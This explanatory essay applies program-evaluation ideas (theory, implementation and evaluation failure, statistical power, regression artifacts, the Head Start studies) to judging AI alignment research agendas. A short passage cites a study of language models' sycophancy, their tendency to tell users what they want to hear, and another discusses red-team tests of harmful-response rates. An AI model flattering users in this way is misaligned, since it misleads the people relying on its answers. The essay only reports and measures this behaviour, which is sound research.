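# Evaluation failure as an explanation for disappointing research programs

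## Three explanations for a disappointing result

Program evaluation is the branch of social science that studies whether an organized effort, such as a job-training scheme or a public health campaign, did what its sponsors wanted. When a program seems to have failed, people tend to blame the idea or the staff who carried it out, but sometimes the evaluation is at fault. An evaluation failure is a verdict that is wrong because of how someone assessed the program. This possibility matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because funders and laboratories have to decide which alignment agendas to keep paying for. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of alignment research with its own account of how it would succeed.

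In an invented example, a foundation pays six researchers for two years to work on a familiar fault of language models, the systems behind chatbots, which state false answers as confidently as true ones. The researchers think ordinary training causes this because it rewards plausible answers over expressions of doubt. They plan to have people check a large set of a model's answers, then train the model to attach a warning to the kinds of answer it tends to get wrong. The foundation and the researchers agree that wrong answers on a public test of 1,000 questions should fall from 400 to 200. Two years later, the model still gets 380 wrong.

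One possible explanation is a theory failure, in which the team carried out the program as intended but the idea behind it was wrong. In this case, the checkers did their work and the training ran as planned, but nothing inside the model distinguished the answers it would get wrong from the ones it would get right, so the training had nothing to build on.

Another possible explanation is implementation failure, where the team never properly put the idea into practice. Perhaps checking turned out to be slow and expensive, the checkers got through one answer in fifty, and the team filled in the rest with automatic guesses. In that case, the 380 is not evidence about whether the idea works.

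It is also possible that the training worked. Of the 380 wrong answers, 300 now carry a warning, and hardly any of the right answers do. About one in nine answers without a warning is wrong, down from two in five before the training. Users are much better off, but the test counts a wrong answer as wrong with or without a warning, so the score barely moved.

The number is 380 under all three explanations, but the foundation's best response depends on which one is true. It should drop the idea if the theory failed, and pay for proper checking if the implementation failed. If the evaluation failed, it only needs to rescore the answers it already has.

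### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between theory failure and implementation failure is older than the concern about evaluation. Carol Weiss, an evaluation researcher at Harvard, traced it to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research* in a 1997 chapter, to which Rogers (2007) later added a commentary in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. According to Weiss, Suchman held that a program might not succeed either because it did not carry out the intended activities, which she called implementation failure, or because the activities did not produce the desired effects, which she called theory failure.

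Suchman's own labels were slightly different. In an article reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research* (Caro, 1971), he drew a chain from an activity, through a causal process it should change, to a desired effect. He wrote "program failure" under the first step and "theory failure" under the second. In one of his examples, an obesity clinic, an evaluation can show whether patients who attend lose weight. Suchman left the question about the theory, whether losing weight then prevents heart disease, to medical research.

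The two versions classify a common case differently. Suppose the clinic's staff deliver every session, the patients turn up, and nobody loses weight. Suchman's diagram classifies this as a program failure. Under Weiss's wording it is a theory failure, because the activities went ahead and had no effect. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduced the diagram and objected, roughly, that if a program has not shifted the causal process, that is already a reason to question its theory. They seem to be right. "These sessions make people lose weight" is also a theory, and the clinic tested it fairly. The term "implementation failure" is more useful when kept for cases in which nobody gave the idea a fair test.

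In her 1972 book *Evaluation Research*, Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on each link between a program and its intended effect. She gave a "process model" of a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes. The visits might raise reading scores because teachers come to understand the home culture, because parents start to help with homework, or because someone notices a health problem that was holding the child back. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* lists fifteen assumptions behind a job-training program, from young people hearing about the course to employers keeping them on. Some concern delivery, such as whether the trainers turn up and teach well, and others concern the world outside the program, such as whether the area has jobs with adequate pay.

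By 1997 Weiss was using two terms that are easy to confuse with the two failures. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay on an evaluation newsletter, quotes her definitions. "Implementation theory" is the assumption that a program will get its results if staff conduct it as planned, with enough quality and intensity. "Programmatic theory" covers the mechanisms between the delivery of a service and its outcomes, especially how participants respond. Both are theories, so a program can follow its plan and still disprove its implementation theory. *How Can Theory-Based Evaluation Make Greater Headway?* (Weiss, 1997) lists confusion between the two theories among the problems of the approach, along with measurement error.

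Peter Rossi, an American sociologist who spent decades evaluating social programs, cut the matter differently. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, named three kinds of fault:

- Problem theory: the designers misunderstand what causes the problem.
- Program theory: they understand the problem but translate that understanding into the wrong program.
- Implementation: the organizations, resources or activities that deliver the program are inadequate.

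A fault in either the problem theory or the program theory counts as theory failure. In the invented agenda, the problem theory is that ordinary training produces the assured tone, the program theory is that verified answers and warnings can correct it, and the implementation is the checking. Rossi left evaluation off the list because he had considered the complaint that evaluation methods were to blame and was not convinced.

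Rossi's examples show that one program can have more than one of these faults. Many attempts to rehabilitate prisoners assumed that criminality was a personality disorder, an idea Rossi thought was no help in explaining crime rates or designing policy. Prison therapy does fit that assumption. But when California ran group counseling in its prisons during the 1960s, it used guards as group leaders and asked prisoners and guards to be candid with each other. Better leaders might have fixed the delivery, but the program would still have been based on a mistaken account of crime.

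Rossi conceded that faults in program theory and in implementation are hard to tell apart in practice. To recognize a good program that staff delivered badly, an evaluator needs some cases in which staff delivered it well. In Houston, police officers telephoned about 230 crime victims over a year to ask how they were doing. Most were victims of property theft, and the officers could offer little beyond referrals to other agencies. The victims thought no better of the police afterward than victims who got no call. Sympathetic calls may have been the wrong idea, or they may have been a good idea carried out with too little help. Rossi guessed that the calls would have worked with substantial help attached, but the Houston results were not enough to tell.

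The paper is better known for its Iron Law, which says that the expected value of any net impact assessment of a large social program is zero. Net impact is the difference a program makes over what would have happened without it. Rossi (1978) had introduced the law as a candidate for an "empirical law" emerging from a decade of evaluations. The 1987 paper added a Stainless Steel Law, which says that the better designed the assessment, the more likely it is to find no net impact. Rossi argued that people who would have improved anyway often select themselves into a program or are picked by administrators, and that weak designs credit the program with their improvement while good designs don't. He treated the laws as statistical regularities and listed many exceptions. For example, Medicaid got medical care to poor people, and federally funded family planning clinics reduced births in the areas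 where they operated.

Strictly, the Iron Law is about the results of evaluations. A long run of zeros could occur because programs do nothing or because evaluations fail to detect their effects. The Stainless Steel Law is some evidence against the second explanation, since crude methods were making programs look better than they were. It does not rule out that explanation, because a design can remove one source of overestimation and still be too insensitive to detect a modest effect.

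In *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*, Chen (1990) argued that "black box" evaluations, which compare what goes into a program with what comes out and ignore everything in between, cannot explain a reported failure. The theory may have been incorrect, the implementation poor, the treatment too weak, or the measurement of the effect not sensitive enough. Chen added that a crude overall estimate can conceal a true effect, and cited the experiments with payments to released prisoners. He also reported that Lipsey and colleagues reviewed 175 evaluation studies in 1985 and found that most had not built any prior theory of the program into their design.

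Evaluators can look for the point where a program failed by measuring its intermediate steps. *Purposeful Program Theory*, a textbook, uses the example of a program that hands out apples to improve people's health. The apples make fresh fruit more available, people eat them, they take in more vitamin C, and their health improves. If health does not improve, the evaluator checks each step. People may not have eaten the apples, or, as *Essence of Program Theory*, a chapter on the same example, suggests, the apples may have been too small or too unripe to do any good. This is good practice, but each step needs its own measurement, and an inaccurate blood test for vitamin C would lead the evaluator to look for a fault in a program that works.

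Nicoletta Stame's 2010 article, "What Doesn't Work? Three Failures, Many Answers", gives methodology failure, where the evaluator is at fault, equal standing with theory failure and implementation failure. *Counter-factuals and counter-theories* (2010), a blog post by an evaluator of aid projects, reproduces her section on rival explanations. In that section, she discusses Robert Yin's proposal that evaluators should look for competing explanations of a result, as detectives and journalists do, and test them against the evidence. She pairs it with Weiss's advice to trace a program's theory and also rule out other possible causes of the outcome.

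In this literature, "evaluation failure" can also mean that the evaluation itself breaks down, as opposed to reaching a wrong verdict. Hills (2019), in *Complexity and Evaluation Failure*, reviewed a book of 22 evaluations that went wrong, and most of them failed in this way. Companies withheld data, sponsors quarreled over the purpose, or a new manager complained and the contract ended. *Why Do Evaluations of eHealth Programs Fail?* (2010) likewise separates why electronic health programs fail from why their evaluations do not deliver the insights people expect. An evaluation that collapses leaves a funder with no verdict, whereas a wrong verdict is dangerous because the funder acts on it.

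### Real progress and reported progress

A wrong verdict can go in either direction.

| | Evaluation reports progress | Evaluation reports no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Real progress | Correct verdict of success | Missed progress (false negative) |
| No real progress | Illusory progress (false positive) | Correct verdict of failure |

The invented agenda is a case of missed progress if the warnings work but the test does not count them. A badly chosen standard can also hide progress. As *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* points out, an evaluator who sets the standard too high will fail a program that has a positive effect. If wrong answers had instead fallen to 190, the foundation would have celebrated, but the progress could have been illusory. If the test questions were in the training data, the model might do no better than before on questions it had not seen.

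Disappointed people have a reason to look for progress that an evaluation missed, but hardly anyone involved in a success has a reason to check whether it was real. *The Logic of Evaluation* (1975) describes how often people try a treatment, claim success if events turn in their favor, and suppress the matter if they do not. *Counter-factuals and counter-theories* examines an apparent success in a Vietnamese district. Between 1997 and 2006, poverty there fell most among households that had belonged to a savings and credit program throughout, and least among those that had never joined. Aging alone might have explained this seemingly ideal result, because the program had aimed at the poorest families, who typically have many small children, and those children grow up and start to earn. Neither the sponsors nor the local organization was much interested in following this up, so the question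 stayed open.

Theory failure and implementation failure usually put an agenda in the bottom row of the table. An evaluation failure is a mistake about which row the agenda is in, so it can combine with the other two. For example, an agenda with a wrong theory can also have a misleading test that makes it look successful. A sloppy evaluation may also reach the right verdict by luck. That doesn't count as an evaluation failure here, although the evaluation is still unreliable.

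### Milestones, benchmarks and funder reviews

Alignment agendas seldom get anything like the formal impact assessments that Rossi had in mind. People mostly judge them using three instruments, each of which measures something narrower than whether the agenda is making progress.

A milestone is a result that a team promises to deliver by a certain date, such as a set of verified answers by month nine. Milestones are a reasonable check on implementation because they show whether the team delivered what it promised on time. They provide little evidence about the theory, since a team can meet every milestone while pursuing an idea that does not work.

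A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the 1,000 questions in the example. The score measures how well a system does on those tasks under that rule, usually in comparison with other systems. It may have nothing to do with the property that matters for the agenda.

In a funder review, funders read reports, talk to the team and perhaps consult outside experts to decide whether the next grant should go to this team or somewhere else. They can refuse for reasons unrelated to progress. The work may be going well and have other backers, or a cheaper group may be doing the same thing. Researchers therefore misread a refusal if they treat it as a finding about the agenda.

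These instruments also change what people do. Rossi described how Washington and Minneapolis stopped treating public drunkenness as an offense and asked the police to take drunks to detoxification centers. The officers did not make the trips because, unlike arrests, they did not count toward an officer's record. A team whose renewal depends on a benchmark has a similar reason to neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out.

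### How a research agenda differs from a social program

The evaluators' distinctions apply fairly well to alignment research, but their methods apply less well, starting with the control group. An evaluator of a job-training program can hold a lottery among applicants and compare the winners with the losers. Researchers can do something similar within an agenda by training one model with their method and another without it, but nobody can run the whole field twice, once with the agenda and once without. Other research groups don't provide a clean comparison either, because they read each other's papers and borrow what works. Hills recounts an evaluation that found no significant difference between participants who received new resources and those who did not. The evaluator then realized that the two groups were closely connected and that the people without the new resources were getting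 other kinds of support. Two alignment teams can easily be connected in the same way, and the more useful the first team's results are, the smaller the difference between the teams will look.

Research agendas also change while they run, because good researchers change course when results come in. Rossi thought that a constantly changing program could not ordinarily be evaluated rigorously, because nobody can say what the treatment is, and that such programs needed new procedures or no evaluation at all. If the invented team drops warnings in its second year and starts work on something more promising, the 380 applies only to the work it dropped.

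A job-training program that places nobody in work has done nothing for its trainees, but a research team that shows convincingly why its idea cannot work has produced knowledge and may save other teams years. A theory failure in research can therefore coexist with real progress, which makes the rows of the table harder to apply than they look. It also means that any failed agenda can be defended by saying that everyone learned a lot. That defense is stronger if the team and the funder agreed at the outset which negative findings would count, and if the finding rules out something that other people were seriously considering.

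The last difference is when the final outcome can be measured. Suchman observed that few programs attack their ultimate objective directly. They try to change an intermediate step and rely on a theory that this will lead to the objective. For the obesity clinic, medical researchers can eventually check whether weight loss prevents heart disease. An alignment agenda may aim at systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers can only measure the intermediate steps, on current models. Even when the final outcome can be observed, an early measurement can mislead. Weiss describes a welfare-to-work program in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success because, after two years, employment was about 6 percent higher among participants than in the control group. Some of that difference had faded by the five-year follow-up.

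## Working out what the evaluation could have detected

An evaluator who reports "no effect" may have measured the effect precisely and found it close to zero, or measured it so roughly that a large effect could have gone unnoticed. A funder should check which of these happened before asking what went wrong with an agenda, because a rough measurement doesn't establish that anything went wrong.

Education researchers often face this problem. A 2013 review covered 77 sound randomized trials sponsored by the US Institute of Education Sciences, in which chance decided who got a program. Only seven found a positive effect. In 2019 Robin Jacob, Fred Doolittle, James Kemple and Marie-Andrée Somers published a framework for interpreting disappointing trials. They define a null result as an estimated effect that is small and has a narrow confidence interval. The interval is the range of true effects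 that fit the data reasonably well, and both of its ends must be too small to matter in practice.

On this definition an evaluation can come out in five ways:

- a precise positive estimate
- a precise negative estimate
- a null result
- an imprecise estimate
- a mixed result, with effects on some outcomes or groups and none on others

People often call a result null just because it isn't statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. Suppose a funder would pay for a gain of 10 points on some test. An estimate of 2 points with a confidence interval from −1 to 5 is a null result, because it rules out the gain the funder wants. The same estimate with an interval from −12 to 16 rules out very little.

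Jacob and her colleagues recommend that evaluators ask whether the expected effect was realistic, what the program cost, and whether earlier studies found similar results before looking for causes. Evaluators should then check the evaluation's own methods, including its sample size, outcome measures and control group. If the methods were sound, they should examine how staff delivered the program, and finally the theory behind it. Jacob and her colleagues expected researchers to find a faulty theory the hardest explanation to accept, because it challenges long-held beliefs.

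### How large an effect to expect

Their example of an unrealistic expectation is a six-week summer program for fourth and fifth graders. Pupils of that age gain 0.30 to 0.40 standard deviations on standardized tests in a full year. (The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.) The higher figure is about 0.03 a month, so six weeks at that rate would add about 0.05. Even a program twice as effective as ordinary school would add only about 0.10.

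Few trials could detect a gain that small. The earliest group-randomized trials that the Institute funded, between 2002 and 2004, could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.40 to 0.90 standard deviations, depending on the trial. By 2006 to 2008, that minimum had fallen to between 0.18 and 0.40. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.18 would take about thirteen times as many schools.

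Expected effects also shrink when a program works through several steps. Pupils score about 0.10 standard deviations higher when their teacher's mathematics teaching is one standard deviation more ambitious. Most training courses shift teaching practice by 0.10 to 0.60 standard deviations, so they should be expected to raise pupils' scores by at most 0.01 to 0.06. An alignment agenda that builds tools for other researchers has the same problem if its funder looks only at how finished models behave.

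Rossi mostly rejected the idea that evaluation methods explained the poor record of social programs, but he conceded that evaluations had too little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. He thought planners underestimated how complex social problems are and so expected too much of even the best programs. As a result, he wrote, "we under-design our evaluations", which then lack the power to detect the small effects that programs are likely to have. In a Baltimore experiment he cited, three months of small payments to released prisoners cut re-arrests by 8 percent. That reduction was worth far more than it cost, but an evaluation designed to detect a halving of re-arrests would probably have missed it.

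### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an evaluation would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the true value by chance. For a test at the usual 5% significance level:

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

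An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were that large, about half of all estimates would fall below the threshold by chance. For 80% of estimates to reach the threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above it.

Suppose researchers train one model with a new method and another without it, then test each on its own separate set of 200 questions. Both get about half right. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 5 points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 14 points. This evaluation would detect a true 10-point gain in accuracy only about half the time, and a 7-point gain less than a third of the time.

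These numbers are typical of real studies. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) is about models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With groups of 200, it has 80% power only for differences of 14 points or more when rates are near 50%. Pooling the models gave 1,200 cases on each side and a clear difference of 12.8 points, but the comparisons for individual models had power of only 42% to 80%. A researcher who had tested just one model could easily have reported no effect. The study also reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. The paper rightly calls this inconclusive and does not count it as evidence against the idea.

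The invented agenda from the previous section gives a different result. Its model got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before the program and 380 afterward, an improvement of 2 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.2 points, even ignoring the precision gained by using the same questions both times, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 6 points better. The agreed target was 20 points. Unless the foundation would have been satisfied with a 6-point improvement, this is a null result on that test, and low power doesn't explain it. If the evaluation is at fault, the problem is what the test counts, which more questions would not fix.

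It is best to calculate the minimum detectable effect before running the evaluation. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues for doing this when comparing language models with their quantized versions, which store numbers less precisely to save memory. It describes these comparisons as routinely underpowered.

Calculating power from the observed effect only restates the significance test. An estimate right at the significance threshold always gives a power of about 50%, and a weaker one gives less, so every disappointing result looks underpowered. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends on the standard error and not on the observed effect. Berk (2005), in *Knowing When to Fold ’Em*, warned against calculating power from the observed effect, though he suspected that low power explained some null findings in a study of three crime-control programs.

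*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memory drifts between language models, observed an effect of 0.009 on its scale, but with 172 cases its minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. It correctly concludes that it cannot distinguish no effect from one too small to detect. It also estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. That estimate is much less reliable, because the interval around 0.009 runs from −0.014 to 0.033, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

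Sometimes researchers hope to find no difference, as when a safety technique is supposed to leave a model's other abilities intact. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this, because a tiny test would almost always produce one. Researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than some margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out an audit of claims that compression leaves accuracy unchanged. The audit calculates how many questions an equivalence test would need, using a margin of 2 points unless the claim states its own. If the original evaluation had fewer, the audit labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", meaning that the evaluation was too small to support the claim, though it may still be true.

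### Getting more precision from a test

The cheapest improvement is to give both models the same questions and analyze the difference on each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard error for such a paired comparison:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, r is positive and much of the noise cancels. In the example with 200 questions, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the standard error from 5 points to 3.5 and the minimum detectable effect from 14 to about 10. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take twice as many questions. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models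 and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score, as the formula gives at r = 0.5.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so it helps to ask several times and average. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang did a similar calculation for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two typical models tested separately have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These are thresholds for significance, so a true difference of exactly 11 points would reach significance only half the time when the models are tested separately. For 80% power, the true difference would have to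 be about 15 points.

Averaging repeated answers can't remove the luck of which questions are on the test. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, because a calculation for detecting a 3-point difference between two models gives 969. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores but mistakenly uses the variance for a correlation of one third. Correcting this gives about 730. The calculation also assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary from one answer to the next. If each model instead gives a single right-or-wrong answer to each question, with accuracy near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,200 questions.

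All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error was three times as large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The size of the effect depends on how alike the grouped questions are. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, taking 40 tasks from just two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

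If no formula fits, an evaluator can find the minimum detectable effect by simulation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had data from only 12 clusters with correlated results, and the standard formulas would have overstated its power. It instead simulated data with an effect of known size, ran its real analysis, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often the analysis detected the effect. The minimum detectable effect is the size at which the analysis detects the effect 80% of the time.

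Very small tests need different methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are far too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the usual formula gives its score a standard error of zero, even though 30 correct answers can't prove that the model never makes mistakes. They recommend Bayesian and other methods that avoid this problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, recommend in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* fitting an explicit statistical model to the results, which also yields estimates of how hard each question is.

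Some evaluations stay too weak whatever the analyst does. Miller suggests calculating the minimum detectable effect before deciding whether the test is worth running. Berk goes further, arguing that researchers who can't get an adequate design should not evaluate at all, even if the policy question is vital. A funder still has to decide about the next grant, but it can do so without treating a weak test as conclusive.

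### When the failure is already rare

Many alignment agendas try to reduce behavior that is already uncommon, which makes statistical power much harder to get. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considered a model that gives harmful responses to 1% of test prompts and an improvement that halves the rate. Across eight widely used test suites, the power to detect the improvement ranged from 15% to 59%, and on most of them the improvement would probably not produce a statistically significant result. For AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the power was 23%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model, or 4,700 with a two-sided test.

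Kaur works at a security company's research lab and assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them. Two of the eight suites measure something other than harm rates: one counts refusals of harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. But the calculation needs only a harm rate and a number of prompts, so a funder can redo it with better figures. Power rises quickly as failures become more common, and at a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

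Kaur also calculated how much a funder can learn from a test that finds no harmful responses. If 520 independent prompts produce none, the true rate on prompts like those is probably below 0.57%. This result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% harm rate as from one with a 1% rate, so it is good evidence for the safer model. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a model with a 0.05% rate as from one with a 0.1% rate, so the funder learns almost nothing about which of those two was tested.

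### What one verdict should do to a funder's belief

A funder needs those ratios to update its opinion of an agenda. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a verdict equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the verdict is if the agenda works than if it doesn't.

If 300 of 1,000 agendas work, a funder who knows nothing else should give each a 30% chance. An evaluation with a 5% false positive rate gives a negative verdict to 665 of the 700 agendas that don't work. If its power is 50%, it also gives a negative verdict to 150 of the 300 that do. Of these 815 negative verdicts, 150 are wrong, so an agenda with a negative verdict still has an 18% chance of working. At 90% power, only 30 working agendas get a negative verdict, and the chance falls to about 4%.

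| Power | False-positive rate | Chance it works after a negative verdict | Chance it works after a positive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 5% | 4% | 89% |
| 90% | 40% | 7% | 49% |

If an evaluation has 90% power and a 40% false-positive rate, a positive result raises the chance that an agenda works from 30% to only 49%. Out of 1,000 such agendas, 270 of the 300 that work would pass, along with 280 of the 700 that don't.

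A team that tests each outcome at the usual 5% level still has a 40% false-positive rate if it measures ten unrelated outcomes and announces success when any of them is significant. The 5% accounts only for false positives due to chance, so a benchmark that measures the wrong property can push the rate higher. Kaur similarly points out that a procedure for provoking harmful behavior is worthless as a test if it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and just as often against safe ones.

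At AdvBench's 23% power, a failure to find a significant reduction in harm should lower a 30% chance that the agenda works only to about 26%. A funder that canceled the agenda on that evidence would be acting almost entirely on its prior opinion. Even with 50% power, someone who started at 60% would still be at 44% after a negative result, so two reasonable people can read the same result and disagree about the next grant. A run of negative results would bring them closer, provided the evaluations didn't all share the same fault.

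The calculation also depends on how large a gain a working agenda would produce, because an evaluation has more power to detect larger effects. The evaluation with two separate sets of 200 questions has 80% power if a working agenda would add 14 points, and less than 30% if it would add 7. A funder who hasn't decided how large a gain to expect can't judge how strongly a negative result counts against the agenda.

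Reducing the result to a yes or no also loses information. Suppose that the agenda either adds 14 points or does nothing, that the standard error is 5 points, and that the observed gain is 9. The verdict is negative because the gain isn't significant, but a gain of 9 is about three times as likely if the agenda works as if it doesn't. It should raise the funder's probability that the agenda works from 30% to 57%. An observed gain of zero would have produced the same verdict but lowered that probability to below 1%. A funder who hears only "no significant improvement" should ask for the estimate and its standard error.

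## Checking what the program was compared with

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate can still be wrong if the control group was ahead of the participants from the start or was getting similar help elsewhere. Evaluations of Head Start, an American preschool program, had both problems at different times. Experiments with payments to released prisoners had a fair comparison, but the overall effect they measured may have combined a benefit and a harm that roughly cancelled out.

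### Head Start and its control group

Head Start, a federal program for young children from poor families, began in 1965. By 1969 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which paid for it, wanted a quick evaluation and hired the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University. Nobody had tested the children before they entered the program, so the researchers compared former pupils, by then in the first three grades of school, with children from the same neighborhoods who had been eligible for Head Start but had never gone. The former pupils came from 104 centers, 75 of which ran only in summer. The researchers matched the two groups on age, sex, ethnic background and kindergarten attendance, and adjusted the test scores for the occupation and education of the head of the household.

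According to Barnow (1973), in *Evaluating Project Head Start*, most of the analyses in the Westinghouse report found that Head Start's summer program had no effect or a negative one, and that the full-year program had a small positive effect. The report recommended phasing out the summer program.

In 1970 the psychologist Donald Campbell and his colleague Albert Erlebacher objected that this design would make a program with no effect look harmful. Head Start offered its places to the neediest children, so the untreated children in the same neighborhood were probably more able on average. Matching and statistical adjustment remove only part of such a gap, and the rest makes the program look less effective than it was.

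### How matching can make a useless program look harmful

Suppose the children in a program have an average true ability of 90 on some test and the children available as controls average 100. The evaluator's pretest has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores within each group reflects real differences and 20% is luck on the day. To make the groups comparable, the evaluator picks children from both groups who scored 95 on the pretest.

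These children have the same score but probably not the same ability. A child who scores 95 in a group that averages 90 has probably had a good day, and one who scores 95 in a group that averages 100 has probably had a bad day. On a second test, luck evens out and each child's expected score moves back toward the average of the child's own group:

expected later score = 0.2 × group average + 0.8 × pretest score

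This gives 18 + 76 = 94 for the program children and 20 + 76 = 96 for the controls. The program had no effect, but in the evaluation it appears to have lowered the children's scores by 2 points. Statisticians call this a regression artifact. Its size is the unreliable share of the pretest multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.2 × 10. A program that raised scores by 2 points would appear to have no effect.

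Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, simulated a case like this with a program that had no effect and a pretest with a reliability of 0.5. The estimated harm was almost 9 standard errors from zero with 500 simulated children and 15 with 2,000, so the larger sample made a nonexistent harm look more certain.

The Westinghouse researchers were in a worse position than the evaluator in the example because they had no pretest. They had to rely on the parents' jobs and schooling, which are a much weaker measure of a child's ability than a test. If such an index had a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of ability, the same 10-point gap would produce a 7-point artifact.

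Comparing average gains instead of matching would give the right answer in this example, since neither group improves. But it fails if the abler children are also learning faster, which is plausible at that age. Campbell and Erlebacher advised against comparing gains.

### How much of the Westinghouse result was an artifact

Defenders of the study replied that the artifact must have been small. Victor Cicirelli, the study's first author, argued that this followed from the groups differing only slightly in social status. Barnow rejected this argument because the size of the artifact also depends on how social status is related to ability, which nobody had established. But he didn't fully accept Campbell and Erlebacher's objection either, because it depended on the assumption that the controls came from an abler population, which no one could test when families had chosen for themselves whether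 to take part.

The bias depends on how children were admitted to the program. There is none if they were chosen by lottery, or if administrators admitted every child who scored below a cutoff on a pretest and nobody else. With a cutoff, the controls are abler, but the evaluator can adjust for the score that decided admission. This design needs nearly three times as many children as a lottery for the same precision. The bias remains if staff picked children they knew to be struggling, based on knowledge the evaluator doesn't have. Nobody had a record of which methods were used across the country.

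Among first-graders from two-parent families in the summer sample, the Head Start children were poorer than the controls, as Campbell and Erlebacher supposed. Their families' average income was $5,049, against $5,859 for the controls, and they had more brothers and sisters. Yet they scored only 0.17 points lower on the main ability test, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Head Start may have nearly closed a gap between the groups, but there may also have been little gap to close, because income did not predict the scores in that sample in Barnow's 1973 analysis.

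Barnow reanalyzed the data using individual children's scores instead of neighborhood averages, and added more information about their families. He found significant benefits for minority children and for white children whose fathers were absent, but no evidence that these benefits lasted. Bentler and Woodward (1978), in *A Head Start Reevaluation*, tried another statistical model on Head Start data and could not reject the hypothesis of no effect, which, as the previous section explained, does not show that the effect was zero. The reanalyses could not have settled the question, because information about how families and staff had sorted the children was missing, and no statistical model could supply it.

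Campbell wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the artifact almost certainly accounted for the summer program's apparent harmful effects. There is good reason to agree, since a few hours of preschool a day for one summer are unlikely to lower a child's test scores years later. When an evaluation finds that a weak, seemingly harmless program did harm, the most likely explanation is a faulty comparison.

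Incomplete adjustment also makes programs look more effective than they are when they go to people who are already doing well. Campbell gave the example of *Sesame Street*, the children's television program, which children of better-educated parents watched more. These viewers were ahead from the start, and the part of their lead that the adjustment didn't remove looked like an effect of the program. He thought evaluators noticed errors in this direction less often, because they confirmed what evaluators already believed about programs they liked.

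This also limits Rossi's Stainless Steel Law, the rule that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. The law holds if weak designs make programs look better than they are, but weak designs can make programs aimed at the worst-off look worse. Campbell reported that the few studies of preschool and similar programs that used random assignment had much more favorable results than the rest.

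Alignment researchers can easily produce an artifact that makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a team runs a model once on 1,000 questions, keeps the 200 it got wrong, trains the model with a new method, and runs it on those 200 again. Language models often answer the same question differently each time. If the untrained model would get these questions wrong only 60% of the time on average, it would answer about 80 of them correctly on a second run. The team would then report that its method had fixed 40% of the errors, even if the training had no effect. The team can avoid this mistake by running the untrained model a second time on the same 200 questions and using that result as the baseline.

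### What a lottery found

In 2002 the US Department of Health and Human Services began a study of Head Start that avoided the old problem. It used lotteries to decide which of nearly 5,000 three- and four-year-old applicants would get a place. The researchers measured the children's cognitive and social development, their health and their parents' behavior. A later round of data collection followed the children to third grade (National Center for Children in Poverty, 2017).

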